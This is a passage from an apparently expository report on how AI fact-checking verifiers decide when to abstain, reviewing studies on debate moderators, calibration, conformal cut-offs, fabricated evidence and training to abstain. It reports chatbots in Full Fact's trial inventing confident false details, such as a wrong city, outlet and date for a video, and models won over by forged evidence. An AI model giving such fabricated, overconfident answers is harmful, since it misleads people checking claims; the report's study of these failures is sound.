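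The rule can only turn firm verdicts into abstentions. Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues count the correct verdicts it overrode and the errors it repaired, meaning wrong verdicts on claims that deserved "not enough evidence". The rule also withdrew wrong verdicts on claims that had a definite answer, but this does not raise standard accuracy because an abstention on those claims is also marked wrong. Subtracting the overridden correct verdicts from the rise in abstentions gives the approximate total of wrong verdicts withdrawn. That total can be used to estimate how heavily wrong verdicts must be penalized for the rule to improve the overall score.

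| Language model | Correct verdicts overridden | Errors repaired | Wrong verdicts withdrawn, including repairs | An error must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 133 | 11 | about 28 | 5 times a right verdict |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 145 | 29 | about 54 | 2.7 times |
| Mistral 7B | 178 | 77 | about 137 | 1.3 times |

Qwen3 and Llama abstained too often even without the agreement rule. Qwen3 answered "not enough evidence" on 34% of the supported claims, and Llama did so on 24% of the supported claims and 40% of the contradicted ones. Mistral instead gave many verdicts that the evidence did not support, so the rule helped it most per verdict lost. Whether to require agreement therefore depends on whether the first model abstains too often or too rarely.

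The second model, an inference model, was also a poor check, because its disagreement with the language model indicated little about the evidence. When the two disagreed, the language model was right in 76% to 78% of cases and the inference model in only 12% to 14%. The inference model gave a firm verdict on 978 of the 1,025 claims that should have been labelled "not enough evidence", partly because the researchers ignored the probability that a sentence was neutral when they combined the model's scores.

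How much the rule lowers accuracy depends on the mix of claims. It lowered accuracy by 17 to 19 points on the SciFact dataset, where every claim had a definite answer, and by one to three points on the CliniFact dataset. All the contradicted claims in the test came from SciFact, and all the claims with insufficient evidence came from CliniFact, so it is hard to tell whether a model's behaviour on either label is due to the label or to the kind of text in that dataset.

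Debate between models can also produce abstentions. In *Debating Truth*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had one model argue that a claim was true, another argue that it was false, and a third, the moderator, decide. Untrained moderators tended to answer "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence" even when one side had the better case. When Llama 3.1 moderated a debate instead of judging alone, the rate of mistaken "not enough evidence" verdicts rose from 4.5% to 9.4%, and the rate of mistaken "conflicting evidence" verdicts rose from 12.6% to 26.2%.

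He and colleagues suggest that the moderator avoids contradicting either debater. The debaters must take opposite sides on every claim, even clear ones, so a moderator that treats disagreement as a sign of doubt will find every claim doubtful. Debate still raised overall accuracy from 45.6% to 53.4%. In one case, the model judging alone reported conflicting evidence on whether the US Senate had confirmed Amy Coney Barrett on 26 October 2020, because some sources mentioned the following day. The debate showed that she took up her duties on 27 October, and the moderator returned "supported". Some of the neutral verdicts may also have been reasonable, because the system retrieved its own evidence and may have missed what the annotators saw.

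Training the moderator on model-generated debates about AVeriTeC claims cut the two rates to 2.0% and 1.5% and raised accuracy to 72.0%. He and colleagues attribute this to better weighing of arguments. The trained moderator may also have learned how AVeriTeC's labels are distributed. When the debaters had no evidence, training still raised accuracy from 46.0% to 65.0%, close to the 62% that a verifier would score on AVeriTeC's test set by always answering "refuted". A moderator trained this way may continue to favor "refuted" in settings where most claims are true.

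## Verifiers that give a firm verdict without sufficient evidence

On the night of the Elmsby library fire, the right verdict on the arson claim is "unverified", but a verifier could return "true" for several reasons. It might treat a police appeal for witnesses as proof of a crime, or rely on a witness who saw a stranger and ignore another who saw sparks from a fuse box. It might be influenced by stories of library arsons in its training data, or its search might return a forged statement from the fire service. Better searching would prevent only some of these confident errors.

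### Evidence that is on topic but incomplete

Many verifiers learn what "not enough information" means from examples that carry that label, and dataset builders make those examples in very different ways. Qiu and colleagues compared five of them in May 2026, using SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. Each method pairs a claim with something that fails to settle it:

- a fixed marker that stands for "no evidence"
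- a passage about an unrelated subject
- irrelevant sentences from a predictable place in a document
- a near miss, which shares many words with the claim but leaves it open
- sentences from a paper cited for the claim, but not the ones that settle it

Items that use the marker for blank evidence, the unrelated passage or the sentences from a predictable position are easy, because a verifier can recognize them without weighing any evidence. Near misses and leftover sentences from the right paper are hard because they look relevant.

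Qiu and colleagues trained copies of DeBERTa, a small language model, each on one kind of item, and tested them on the other kinds. The copy trained on the "no evidence" marker recognised every such marker but none of the hard items. Two other small models did the same in all five repetitions.

Some of the hard items might have been answerable, so two annotators checked 250 of them. They rejected about 11%, in some cases because the passage supported the claim. The table uses 54 hard items that passed the check and were not used in training.

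| Kind of "not enough information" item used in training | Hard items recognised |
|---|---|
| "No evidence" marker | 0% |
| Sentences from a predictable place | 0% |
| Unrelated passages | 22% |
| Other sentences from the cited paper | 68% |
| Near misses | 69% |
| Both hard kinds | 77% |
| All five kinds | 92% |

Skill on easy items therefore hardly transferred to hard ones. Most of the errors were also in one direction. The copy that learned from predictable sentences labelled 91% of the hard items "supported" and the rest "refuted". A verifier with this bias would confirm the arson rumour based on any article that mentions the library and the fire. Requiring more confidence before a verdict would not help much, since the copy that learned from the marker gave "not enough information" an average probability of only 1.3% on these items.

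A larger language model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, recognised 96% of the hard items without special training. Part of that success came from label bias. On the main test, the model labelled 45% of claims "not enough information" when the correct share was 35%, and 9% "refuted" when the correct share was 23%. Training on the marker items cut its recognition of hard items to 1%. Training on all five kinds of item cut it only to 86% and made the model a better verifier, with labels in nearly the right proportions and an F1 score for "refuted" that rose from 0.53 to 0.80.

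A test of 54 items from one scientific dataset can detect only large effects, but smaller tests on FEVER and on HoVer, whose claims require facts from several articles, produced the same collapse. The result also affects how to interpret the test in which Pavlíček and colleagues withheld the evidence but left in passages written for other claims. Such passages are mostly easy to recognize as insufficient. The judges might have given more unwarranted verdicts if the passages had come close to settling the claim.

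### Evidence on both sides

A verifier may have evidence for and against a claim but report only one side. More searching can't fix this, although it can fill gaps in the evidence. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) measured how often this happens on 285 AVeriTeC claims: 150 labelled "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", 35 "not enough evidence", 50 "supported" and 50 "refuted". Models read the evidence that AVeriTeC's annotators had collected, so a poor search could not have left out one side.

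Xu's prompt strongly encouraged the "conflicting" label. It described four situations that call for it, instructed the models not to label such cases "refuted", and gave three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". Xu also tried a neutral prompt that only named and briefly explained the four labels. The panel in the table is made up of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and decides by majority vote.

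| Judge | Firm verdicts on "conflicting" claims | The same, with the neutral prompt | Firm verdicts on "not enough evidence" claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three | 18.7% | not tested | 17% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63% | 29% |

With the neutral prompt, every judge took a side on about six in ten of the conflicting claims. The detailed instructions prevented many of these errors, but according to Xu's table, they also led the judges to wrongly label between 2 and 15 more of the 100 one-sided claims "conflicting". One passage in the paper's discussion gives the opposite interpretation of these figures. Small gaps between models mean little here, because running gpt-oss-120b on a different hosting service with the same prompt changed 22% of the verdicts.

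Xu's results give little support for majority voting by a panel of models as a safeguard. When the models had only three labels and no way to report a conflict, Claude Haiku alone took a side on 84.0% of the conflicting claims and the panel on 88.7%. On a second test set, which joined contradictory sentences from different versions of Wikipedia articles, voting made no difference. When all four labels were available, the panel made 28 errors, and Xu could examine the votes behind 27 of them. All three members had chosen the same side in 14, and in the other 13 two members had outvoted one that declined to take a side. The panel's rate of 18.7% is lower than any of the newer judges' rates, but the models differ, so voting may not be the reason.

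One alternative is to return "conflicting" whenever any member votes for it. This cut the panel's rate from 18.7% to 10.0%. Across all 285 claims, it lost 11 right verdicts and avoided 15 wrong ones (calculated from the published rates). That net benefit depends on how common conflicting claims are. They made up more than half of Xu's claims, but only 38 of the 500 in the AVeriTeC development set. With AVeriTeC's mix and the same rates, the rule would lose about 47 right verdicts and avoid fewer than ten wrong ones.

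Raising the confidence threshold would not separate the errors from the correct verdicts either, because the panel's average confidence was 0.90 when it wrongly took a side and 0.93 when it gave a correct verdict.

Two of the four judges could often identify the conflict when asked about it. In a fresh conversation, Xu asked each judge whether the evidence contained both substantial support and substantial refutation, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both on 29 of the 44 claims where it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 found both on 28 of 45. On claims they had correctly labelled "supported" or "refuted", they reported both only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively. Because the question was leading, it may have revealed conflicts that played no part in the original verdicts. The other two judges failed Xu's checks on whether the question worked.

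All these rates assume that AVeriTeC's labels are right. One of the 150 claims is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but adds a qualification about prolonged use of N95 masks by patients with lung disease. The panel returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, and many readers would agree with that verdict. Xu had two reviewers label the same 20 claims under written rules. One judged three claims to be conflicting, and the other chose two different ones. Xu did not complete the larger review planned after this trial, so nobody has established how many of the judges' "errors" a careful person would also make.

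### Memory against the evidence

What a language model learned in training can also conflict with the passages it is given. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for such conflicts, called PAVE. A model first judges each claim several times without evidence. If all its verdicts on a claim agree, PAVE treats the model as confident about that claim. The test then gives the model misleading evidence for claims it judged correctly and accurate evidence for claims it judged wrongly.

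The table gives the results for claims on which the models were confident.

| Model | Kept a right answer despite misleading evidence | Corrected a wrong answer after accurate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 30% |
| Phi-4 | 49% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 31% |

Each model kept most of its confidently wrong verdicts even when given accurate evidence. Misreading may explain some of this, because the claims a model gets wrong from memory are probably harder than average. But all seven models corrected a larger share of their errors when their earlier verdicts had varied. DeepSeek-V3, for example, corrected 67% of those errors, compared with 41% of its confident ones. This suggests that a firm memory interferes with reading the evidence.

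Sun and colleagues count it as a success when a model keeps a right answer despite misleading evidence, but this is only partly a good sign in a fact-checker. Mistral-7B did well on that measure and badly on correction, as one would expect of a model that makes little use of evidence, accurate or misleading. A verifier cannot determine in advance whether its memory or the passage is wrong, so a conflict between them is a good reason to search again or abstain. PAVE doesn't show how often the models would have done either, because its main test allows only two labels and excludes claims that a model declined to answer.

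A model's accuracy from memory did not predict how well it withstood misleading evidence. Without evidence, Qwen3-32B judged 88% of the claims correctly and DeepSeek-V3 judged 64% correctly, but both fell to about 45% after seeing misleading evidence.

PAVE also includes 3,995 claims about events from 2024 and 2025, chosen because the models got them wrong without evidence. Given accurate reports, Llama 3 8B corrected 95% of its confident errors and Phi-4 only 24%. Sun and colleagues conclude that models such as Llama accept new information more readily than they revise old beliefs. But every claim in this part is true, so a model that answered "true" whenever it was given a relevant passage would get a nearly perfect score. This could explain Llama's result, especially since Llama also showed weak resistance to misleading evidence.

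### Checking from memory alone

Some users ask a chatbot whether a claim is true without giving it any evidence. Qazi and colleagues tested this in September 2025 with nine models and 5,000 claims already judged by 174 fact-checking organisations, in 47 languages. They used three everyday questions ("Is this true?", "Is this false?" and "Is this true or false?"), asked in the language of the claim, and a longer prompt in which the model played a professional fact-checker. They tested OpenAI's o1-preview only with the longer prompt. Human annotators sorted the answers to the everyday questions into "true", "false" and "other", and put any answer containing "probably" or "partly" into "other".

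The models, which include Llama 2 and GPT-4o, have all been superseded, so their scores are of little use for judging current systems. The contrast between them is still instructive. The last two columns of the table are approximate because the figures for Llama and GPT-4o are the rounded extremes that Qazi and colleagues report.

| Model | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Right verdicts per 100 claims | Wrong verdicts per 100 claims |
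|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | up to 88% | about 60% | 53 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | under 40% | up to 89% | 36 | 4 |
| o1-preview | 72% | 84% | 60 | 12 |

Llama's selective accuracy was hardly better than that of a verifier that answered "false" to every claim, which would have been right 59% of the time. Per hundred claims, o1-preview gave about 24 more right verdicts and eight more wrong ones than GPT-4o, so it was the better choice unless a wrong verdict did more than about three times as much harm as a right one did good.

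Qazi and colleagues treat coverage as a measure of a model's confidence. They conclude that small models are overconfident and large ones underconfident, and liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of less competent people to overrate their ability. They chose coverage because models' stated confidence is unreliable and the probabilities of individual words are hard to interpret in answers of several sentences, but coverage doesn't solve either of these real problems.

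Coverage depends on a model's threshold for giving a firm verdict as well as on its confidence. Suppose a well-calibrated verifier gives a firm verdict only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right. On hard claims, it would have low coverage and high selective accuracy, so Qazi and colleagues' comparison would class it as underconfident, although its confidence would be exactly right. The comparison treated "probably false" as declining to answer, even though it expresses a definite degree of confidence. The fact-checker prompt also substantially raised the coverage of the smaller Llama and Mistral models without giving them any new information about the claims. The results show that the small models gave many wrong firm verdicts, but not what confidence the models would have assigned to them.

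Results also differed between languages and regions. Coverage was lower in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi, the three other languages with the most claims, than in English, and selective accuracy was up to 4.3% lower in Portuguese and Hindi. GPT-4 gave a firm verdict on 27% of Portuguese claims and was right on 81% of those, while Llama 2 7B gave one on 82% and was right on 63% of those.

The regional gap was wider. Qazi and colleagues compared 1,000 claims about the Global North with 1,000 about the Global South, each set split equally between true and false claims. For five of the models, including o1-preview, selective accuracy was between 6% and 12% lower on claims about the South. Coverage fell by 22% to 28% in most of the larger models, but by only about 12% in the two smallest Llama models and o1-preview. People checking claims about the South would therefore get fewer verdicts, and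 less reliable ones. A newsroom there that could afford only a small model would be worst off, because the small models still answered almost as often even though their accuracy fell.

### Fabricated evidence

Even a verifier that ignores what it has memorized and reads every passage carefully will make errors if the passages are false. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 4,800 false claims from eight subject areas, with and without fabricated supporting evidence. Human experts who reviewed the fabricated evidence found 89.5% of it credible. The models rated each claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe).

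Without evidence, the models mostly disbelieved the claims. On the hardest claims, which subtly distorted real news, GPT-5's average rating rose from 1.94 without evidence to 3.91 with the fabricated evidence, and every other model also passed the midpoint of 3. When Wan and colleagues asked for real-or-fake judgements on these claims, accuracy fell by between 43.8% and 82.5% of its original value, so a model that began at 80% accuracy would end up between 45% and 14%. A single piece of evidence raised GPT-5's belief by 85%. When 800 users' questions came with such evidence, GPT-5 changed its recommendation in 29% of cases, sometimes from waiting for confirmation to acting at once.

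Wan and colleagues report that a larger model and a reasoning model were more susceptible to fabricated evidence, but their support for the effect of size is weak. On the hardest claims, Qwen2.5-72B finished with higher belief than the 32-billion-parameter version (3.85 against 3.69), but it also started higher (2.56 against 1.90), so the fabricated evidence raised its belief less. The finding about reasoning is firmer. Qwen-turbo started at about 2 with or without reasoning, and the fabricated evidence raised its belief to 4.05 with reasoning and 3.36 without. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models build on whatever premises they receive, so a consistent set of false premises misleads them more.

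A verifier should move towards a claim when a credible report supports it, so a rise in belief isn't irrational in itself, and these models couldn't look up where the report came from. Because every claim in the test was false, the results can't distinguish gullibility from a normal response to evidence. They do show that a verifier can't establish a passage's reliability just by reading it. In Elmsby, a forged fire-service statement might look perfect, so the system would have to check whether the fire service had published it.

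### Before and after someone publishes the answer

A claim is much easier to verify once a professional has checked it. In November 2025, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* reported a test of 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims from the American fact-checker PolitiFact. For each claim, the models chose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire" (false and ridiculous), or answered "not enough information".

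The 15 models, all from early 2025 or before, did badly from memory alone, with macro-F1 scores of 0.14 to 0.38 across the six ratings. Reasoning models sometimes did slightly better than standard ones, but one did worse. Low scores on a six-point scale don't directly measure confident errors, because rating a "half true" claim "mostly true" counts against a model as much as rating it false.

Web search raised GPT-4o's score from 0.26 to 0.76 and that of its smaller version from 0.23 to 0.57. It didn't help the two Gemini models, which almost never cited a page. The largest and most consistent gains came from the study's "curated context", which was three, six or nine summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, chosen for their similarity to the claim. The summaries improved macro-F1 by an average of 233%, and several models reached about 0.90.

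The study concludes that models can reason well enough and mainly lack the right information, but its results don't show that the models can judge evidence for themselves. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary for the claim being tested was among the first six results 98% of the time. A model could score well by finding that summary and copying its rating. GPT-4o's success with web search has a similar explanation, as 46% of its answers linked to the PolitiFact article about the claim. These systems are still useful for recognising rumours that somebody has already debunked, which is a large part of a platform's work.

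With the summaries supplied, models typically abstained, answering "not enough information", on fewer than 10% of claims. They abstained almost twice as often on claims rated "pants on fire", which is awkward for readers because these are the most blatant falsehoods. The database was less likely to return the matching summary for those claims, so the models may have been reacting to its absence. If so, they did so unreliably, since they often gave a rating when the matching summary was missing, and many of their few abstentions came on claims where it was present. Some of the ratings given without a matching summary may still have been right, because a model could remember the claim or learn something from a related article.

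Full Fact's 2026 trial of chatbots shows what happens before such an article exists. Many of the 39 errors concerned pictures and videos of recent events, including the war between Iran and the US and Israel. One video showed a fire in Glasgow, close to the city's Central station. Grok took it for Tel Aviv under Iranian missile attack, and ChatGPT chose the same city, adding the name of an Israeli news outlet, a date in October 2024 and a street. These details were all wrong, but they would make the answer more convincing than a bare "true".

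When Full Fact's reporters asked the chatbots again after publishing their fact checks, many answers improved. Every chatbot that had accepted the fake picture of a Ryanair window now rejected it, and several corrected answers cited Full Fact. But for each of five other items, at least one chatbot repeated its mistake. Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly said he was not the mayor.

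A model that uses search can pick up falsehoods as well as corrections. One Gemini model's response was correct that there were no reports of Prince William challenging Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, over the city's priorities. But the response also included the false claim that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and cited fake news articles of the kind Full Fact often debunks.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developers' channel and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the pictures and videos themselves. This may well have made the task harder, but a chatbot that couldn't open a picture should have said so. Google said that when it put the same claims to the Gemini website, Gemini "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran that test after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when fact checks were already available for Gemini to find. The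 result is encouraging for people who ask about an old rumour, but it doesn't show how Gemini would have answered on the day the rumour appeared.

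## Methods for making a verifier abstain on the right claims

Any method for making a verifier abstain has two parts: a score that ranks verdicts by how likely they are to be wrong, and a rule that uses the score to decide whether to answer or abstain. The rule is easier to fix because a builder only has to change the cut-off. But if the score often rates correct verdicts as more likely to be wrong than incorrect ones, any cut-off will withhold some correct verdicts, release some incorrect ones, or both.

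### Four ways to score a verdict

| Score | How to compute it | Extra cost per claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | One short request | Ranks answers poorly |
| Token probabilities | Read the probability the model gives to its chosen label | Almost none | Raw values are far too high, and some providers hide them |
| Agreement | Run the model several times and compare the answers | Several full runs | Misses an error that the model repeats every time |
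| Internal activations | Train a small classifier on the model's internal state | Almost none after training | Needs the model's weights and usually labelled examples |

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities on 1,000 multiple-choice trivia questions, using GPT-4o and three open models. They showed each model its own answer and had it rate its confidence on a ten-level scale from "no chance" to "almost certain". Token probabilities were better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.03 to 0.11, compared with 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence.

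That comparison favours the token probabilities, because Kumaran and colleagues had already recalibrated them. They used temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a fixed number before converting them into probabilities. They chose the number using a separate set of questions. If a verifier's raw score for "false" is 6 points higher than for "true", its confidence is 99.8%. Dividing the scores by 4.1, the number they used for GPT-4o, lowers this to 81%. For DeepSeek, they used 29.3. When they recalibrated the stated confidence too, its expected calibration error fell to between 0.005 and 0.032.

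Recalibration corrects confidence scores without changing their order, so it doesn't improve the choice of which claims to withhold. A common measure of ranking, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, and token probabilities had 0.63 to 0.75. Token probabilities are therefore the better basis for abstaining, although even at 0.75 they rank the wrong answer above the right one in a quarter of pairs.

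Internal activations have given mixed results. In Kumaran's study, a classifier trained on Gemma's activations ranked answers slightly worse than token probabilities did. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested five small models and found that activations ranked answers worse than output probabilities did in the two smallest models and better in the other three. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) report that common classifiers of this kind transfer poorly to new material and sometimes do worse than asking the model.

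Changing a model's activations can also change how often it abstains. Kumaran and colleagues varied Gemma's abstention rate from 7% to 66.5% by adding a "high confidence" or "low confidence" pattern to its activations. But its answers were only 5.5 percentage points more accurate at the highest abstention rate than at the lowest, so the patterns did little to make it abstain on the questions it would have answered wrongly.

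### Fitting a cut-off on held-out claims

The simplest rule is to abstain on any claim whose verdict scores below a cut-off. To set the cut-off, the builder runs the verifier on labelled claims held out from training, sorts the verdicts by score, and lowers the cut-off until the share of wrong verdicts above it reaches a chosen limit.

Suppose the limit is 5%, and a proposed cut-off lets through 400 firm verdicts, 12 of them wrong. The observed error rate is 3%, but the long-run rate could be higher. The usual precaution is to calculate a one-sided 95% upper bound, which is the highest long-run error rate at which 12 or fewer errors in 400 verdicts would still occur at least 5% of the time. This bound is just under 5%, so the cut-off passes, but one more error would make it fail. With 3 errors in 100 verdicts, the observed rate is also 3%, but the bound is about 7.6%. Even with no errors,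 a verifier would need at least 59 firm verdicts to pass.

This bound is valid only for a cut-off chosen in advance. If a builder tries fifty cut-offs on the same claims and keeps the best, that cut-off will have done well partly by chance. Wagner avoids this by choosing cut-offs on one set of questions and calculating the bounds on another.

Conformal risk control limits a different quantity, the share of all claims that receive a wrong firm verdict. Let n be the number of held-out claims, W the number that get a wrong firm verdict at a given cut-off, and α the limit. The builder picks the lowest cut-off at which

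(W + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

If the 400 verdicts came from 1,000 held-out claims, the left side is 13/1,001, or 1.3%. The method guarantees that the next claim will receive a wrong firm verdict with probability at most α, averaged over the held-out sets the builder might have drawn. The guarantee holds however bad the score is, because a bad score leads to more abstentions instead of more errors.

This guarantee limits errors as a share of all claims, not as a share of the verdicts released. With a limit of 2%, a verifier that decides only a tenth of the claims could be wrong in a fifth of its verdicts. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*. A publisher is responsible for the verdicts it prints, so it should also limit the error rate among those verdicts, as in the example of 12 errors in 400.

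### When new claims differ from old ones

Both calculations assume that new claims are exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that shuffling the two sets together would make no statistical difference. The guarantees hold when this is true. Wagner repeated a whole certification procedure on 100 random splits of the same questions for each model, and the certified limits failed on fresh questions in at most 5.6% of the cases where the procedure issued a certificate.

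Breaking news violates the assumption in three ways. Archived claims usually have a published investigation for the search to find, while on the night of the Elmsby fire there is only a newspaper report and a police appeal. The base rate also varies between events, as it did between the Ottawa shooting and the Prince concert. Finally, many claims repeat the same rumour. If 100 posts repeat the arson rumour, one misjudgement produces 100 wrong verdicts, but the bound treats each verdict as a separate draw. Counting each rumour once would solve this last problem. The closest substitute for a solution to the other two is to replay old stories using only the evidence available in their first hours.

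*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) shows that a confidence cut-off fitted on one set of trivia questions can work badly on another. Moon recalibrated the confidence of 12 small open models on TriviaQA, then had them answer PopQA questions only when their estimated chance of being right exceeded 75%. They answered 29% of the questions and, under a scoring rule that matched that threshold, did worse than if they had answered none. When the models were recalibrated on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, they abstained too often.

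A single cut-off can also hide differences between kinds of claim. The 12 errors in 400 verdicts might break down like this:

| Verdict | Number | Wrong | Error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "False" | 360 | 4 | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| "True" | 40 | 8 | 20% | about 33% |
| Both | 400 | 12 | 3% | just under 5% |

A verifier can pass an overall error check even when a fifth of its "true" verdicts are wrong. This can easily happen when the held-out claims come from a fact-checking archive, where few claims are true. Separate cut-offs for "true" and "false" would reveal the problem and allow for the different harm each error does. There may also be a technical reason to use them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found across 16 open models that internal signals for truth and falsehood are not mirror images, so a low score for "true" is not the same as a high score for "false".

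The argument for separate cut-offs by language is similar. Qazi and colleagues found lower selective accuracy in Portuguese and Hindi than in English, so a score that corresponds to a 95% chance of being right on English claims may correspond to a lower chance on Hindi ones. But each extra cut-off needs its own held-out claims. To certify a 5% error limit for each of two verdicts in ten languages, a builder would need at least 59 firm verdicts in each of the 20 groups, or 1,180 in total, all of them correct.

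### Two systems built for fact-checking

*R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) is a fact-checking system that estimates confidence in a separate stage. It retrieves Wikipedia passages, and an 8-billion-parameter model writes 16 candidate verdicts, each based on a random selection of the passages. An inference model then scores how well the passages support each candidate. A small statistical model, fitted on 10,000 held-out examples, converts this score and six other features, such as how many candidates agree, into a probability that the verdict is right. The system returns "uncertain" if that probability is below 0.60 or the inference model's score is below 0.55.

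On FEVER, the full system reached 84.7% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for the underlying model. Removing the probability stage lowered accuracy to 77.5% and nearly doubled the Brier score, from 0.083 to 0.161. Abstaining is sometimes correct on FEVER, so these figures combine correct abstentions with correct verdicts, and the main results don't report coverage separately.

The published rule would also treat true and false claims very differently. The inference model's score gives most weight to passages that support the claim and subtracts points when contradiction is stronger than support. A claim that the passages flatly contradict would therefore score about −0.1 at best, and the system would label it "uncertain" instead of "false". The FEVER test must have used a different rule or skipped the cut-off, because a system that never answered "false" could not have a macro-F1 above 0.67,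 and R2VC's was 0.86.

Some of the calibration figures are also inconsistent with each other. On VitaminC, the dataset that supplied the training examples, Dixit and Pandey report 99.8% accuracy, a Brier score of 0.073 and an expected calibration error of 0.008. With almost every verdict right, that Brier score implies an average confidence of at most 93%. The expected calibration error would then be about 0.07 or more.

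Their review of 250 errors is more useful to someone building a verifier. Bad retrieval, especially of passages about the wrong person, place or thing, was the most common cause, and these errors also had the highest confidence. In the Elmsby example, a verifier might refute the arson claim using a report on a fire at a different library. The report would fully support the verdict, so a confidence cut-off would let the error through. A separate check that the passage is about the right library might catch it.

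Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, score a model's certainty and consistency on a claim before searching for evidence. Certainty is the difference between the total probability the model gives to words meaning "true" and the total it gives to words meaning "false". To measure consistency, the model writes one set of explanations assuming the claim is true and another assuming it is false, and an inference model measures how much the two sets contradict each other. For the claim "The capital of Australia is Sydney", a model that has learned the fact well will name Canberra in both sets.

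As an exception, the certainty score is set to 1 if the two most probable words both mean "true". A model that gave "True" 34%, "true" 33% and "False" 32% would count as completely certain, although the combined probability of "true" is only 35 points higher than that of "false". Even so, the combined score was better calibrated than stated confidence. It lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's expected calibration error from 0.24 to 0.13 on the scientific claims in SciFact, and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.39 to 0.21 on HoVer. Those errors are still large for anyone applying a cut-off of 0.9.

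The system uses the two scores to decide how much to search. If both are high, it answers from memory. If one is low, it runs a targeted search, and if both are low, it searches repeatedly. With GPT-4o, its F1 on false claims was 0.62 on SciFact and 0.76 on HoVer, compared with 0.58 and 0.66 for FIRE, a system that uses stated confidence to decide when to search. It also did better than FIRE when both used the same search component, so the two scores account for at least some of the gain.

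None of these routes ends in "unverified", so on the night of the fire the system would search repeatedly, find nothing decisive and still have to choose between "true" and "false". It needs another rule that returns "unverified" when the last search has not settled the claim. The shortcut for confident answers is also risky with news, because a model can repeatedly give the same answer with high confidence when the facts changed last week.

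### Training a model to abstain

A builder can also train the model to decline, instead of filtering its answers. The obvious way is to train it to answer "I'm not sure" to questions it gets wrong, but this requires knowing the right answers. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) tried to train a model to decline without knowing the right answers. They ranked training questions by the average log-probability of the words in the model's answer, then trained the model to decline the lowest-ranked questions and repeat its own answers to the rest.

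Asaria and colleagues compared training with and without labels on six open models at roughly equal coverage. Llama 3.1 8B began with 44.5% of its answers wrong. Training without labels cut this to 16.4%, with the model answering 38% of the questions, and training with labels cut it to 14.9%. They detected no difference between the methods on any model, but this does not show that the methods are equivalent.

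Asaria and colleagues' method can't catch errors the model makes confidently, and it trains the model to repeat them. They report that such errors made up 36% of all items. That figure must come from a setting with much higher coverage, because in the comparison of methods no model answered more than about 7% of the questions wrong.

Terven and colleagues compared training the answering model with training a separate selector, which reads a question and a proposed answer and estimates whether the answer is right. All versions started from Qwen3-14B. The baseline filtered the original model's answers using the model's own recalibrated judgment of them.

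| TriviaQA questions | Filter: coverage | Filter: wrong answers | Selector: coverage | Selector: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 65% | 40.2% | 23.0% | about 41% | 16.2% |
| Threshold of 85% | 0.1% | 0% (of 2 answers) | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| Both together | 20.2% | 23.0% | 30.9% | 14.5% |

At the lower threshold, the selector released about as many answers as the filter, with fewer errors. At the higher threshold, it made a cautious setting usable. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the answering model for right answers and penalised wrong ones, gave inconclusive results that varied between runs. A possible obstacle, according to Terven and colleagues, is that the training compares several sampled responses to the same question. If none of them abstains, a higher penalty lowers every reward by the same amount, so the comparison contains no information about the penalty.

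Despite its advantage, the selector was unsafe on other questions. On NQ-Open, 43% of the answers it released were wrong, and it scored below a system that always abstained. A newsroom that trains a selector on its archive can expect a similar risk when checking ordinary posts.

### Telling the model what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the scoring rule in the prompt so that a model could decide when to abstain. Moon tested this on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, for example, Moon told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was lower, and said that an abstention would earn 75% of the credit for a correct answer. This sets the same break-even point as a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. Some prompts also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

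| Average abstention rate | No rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

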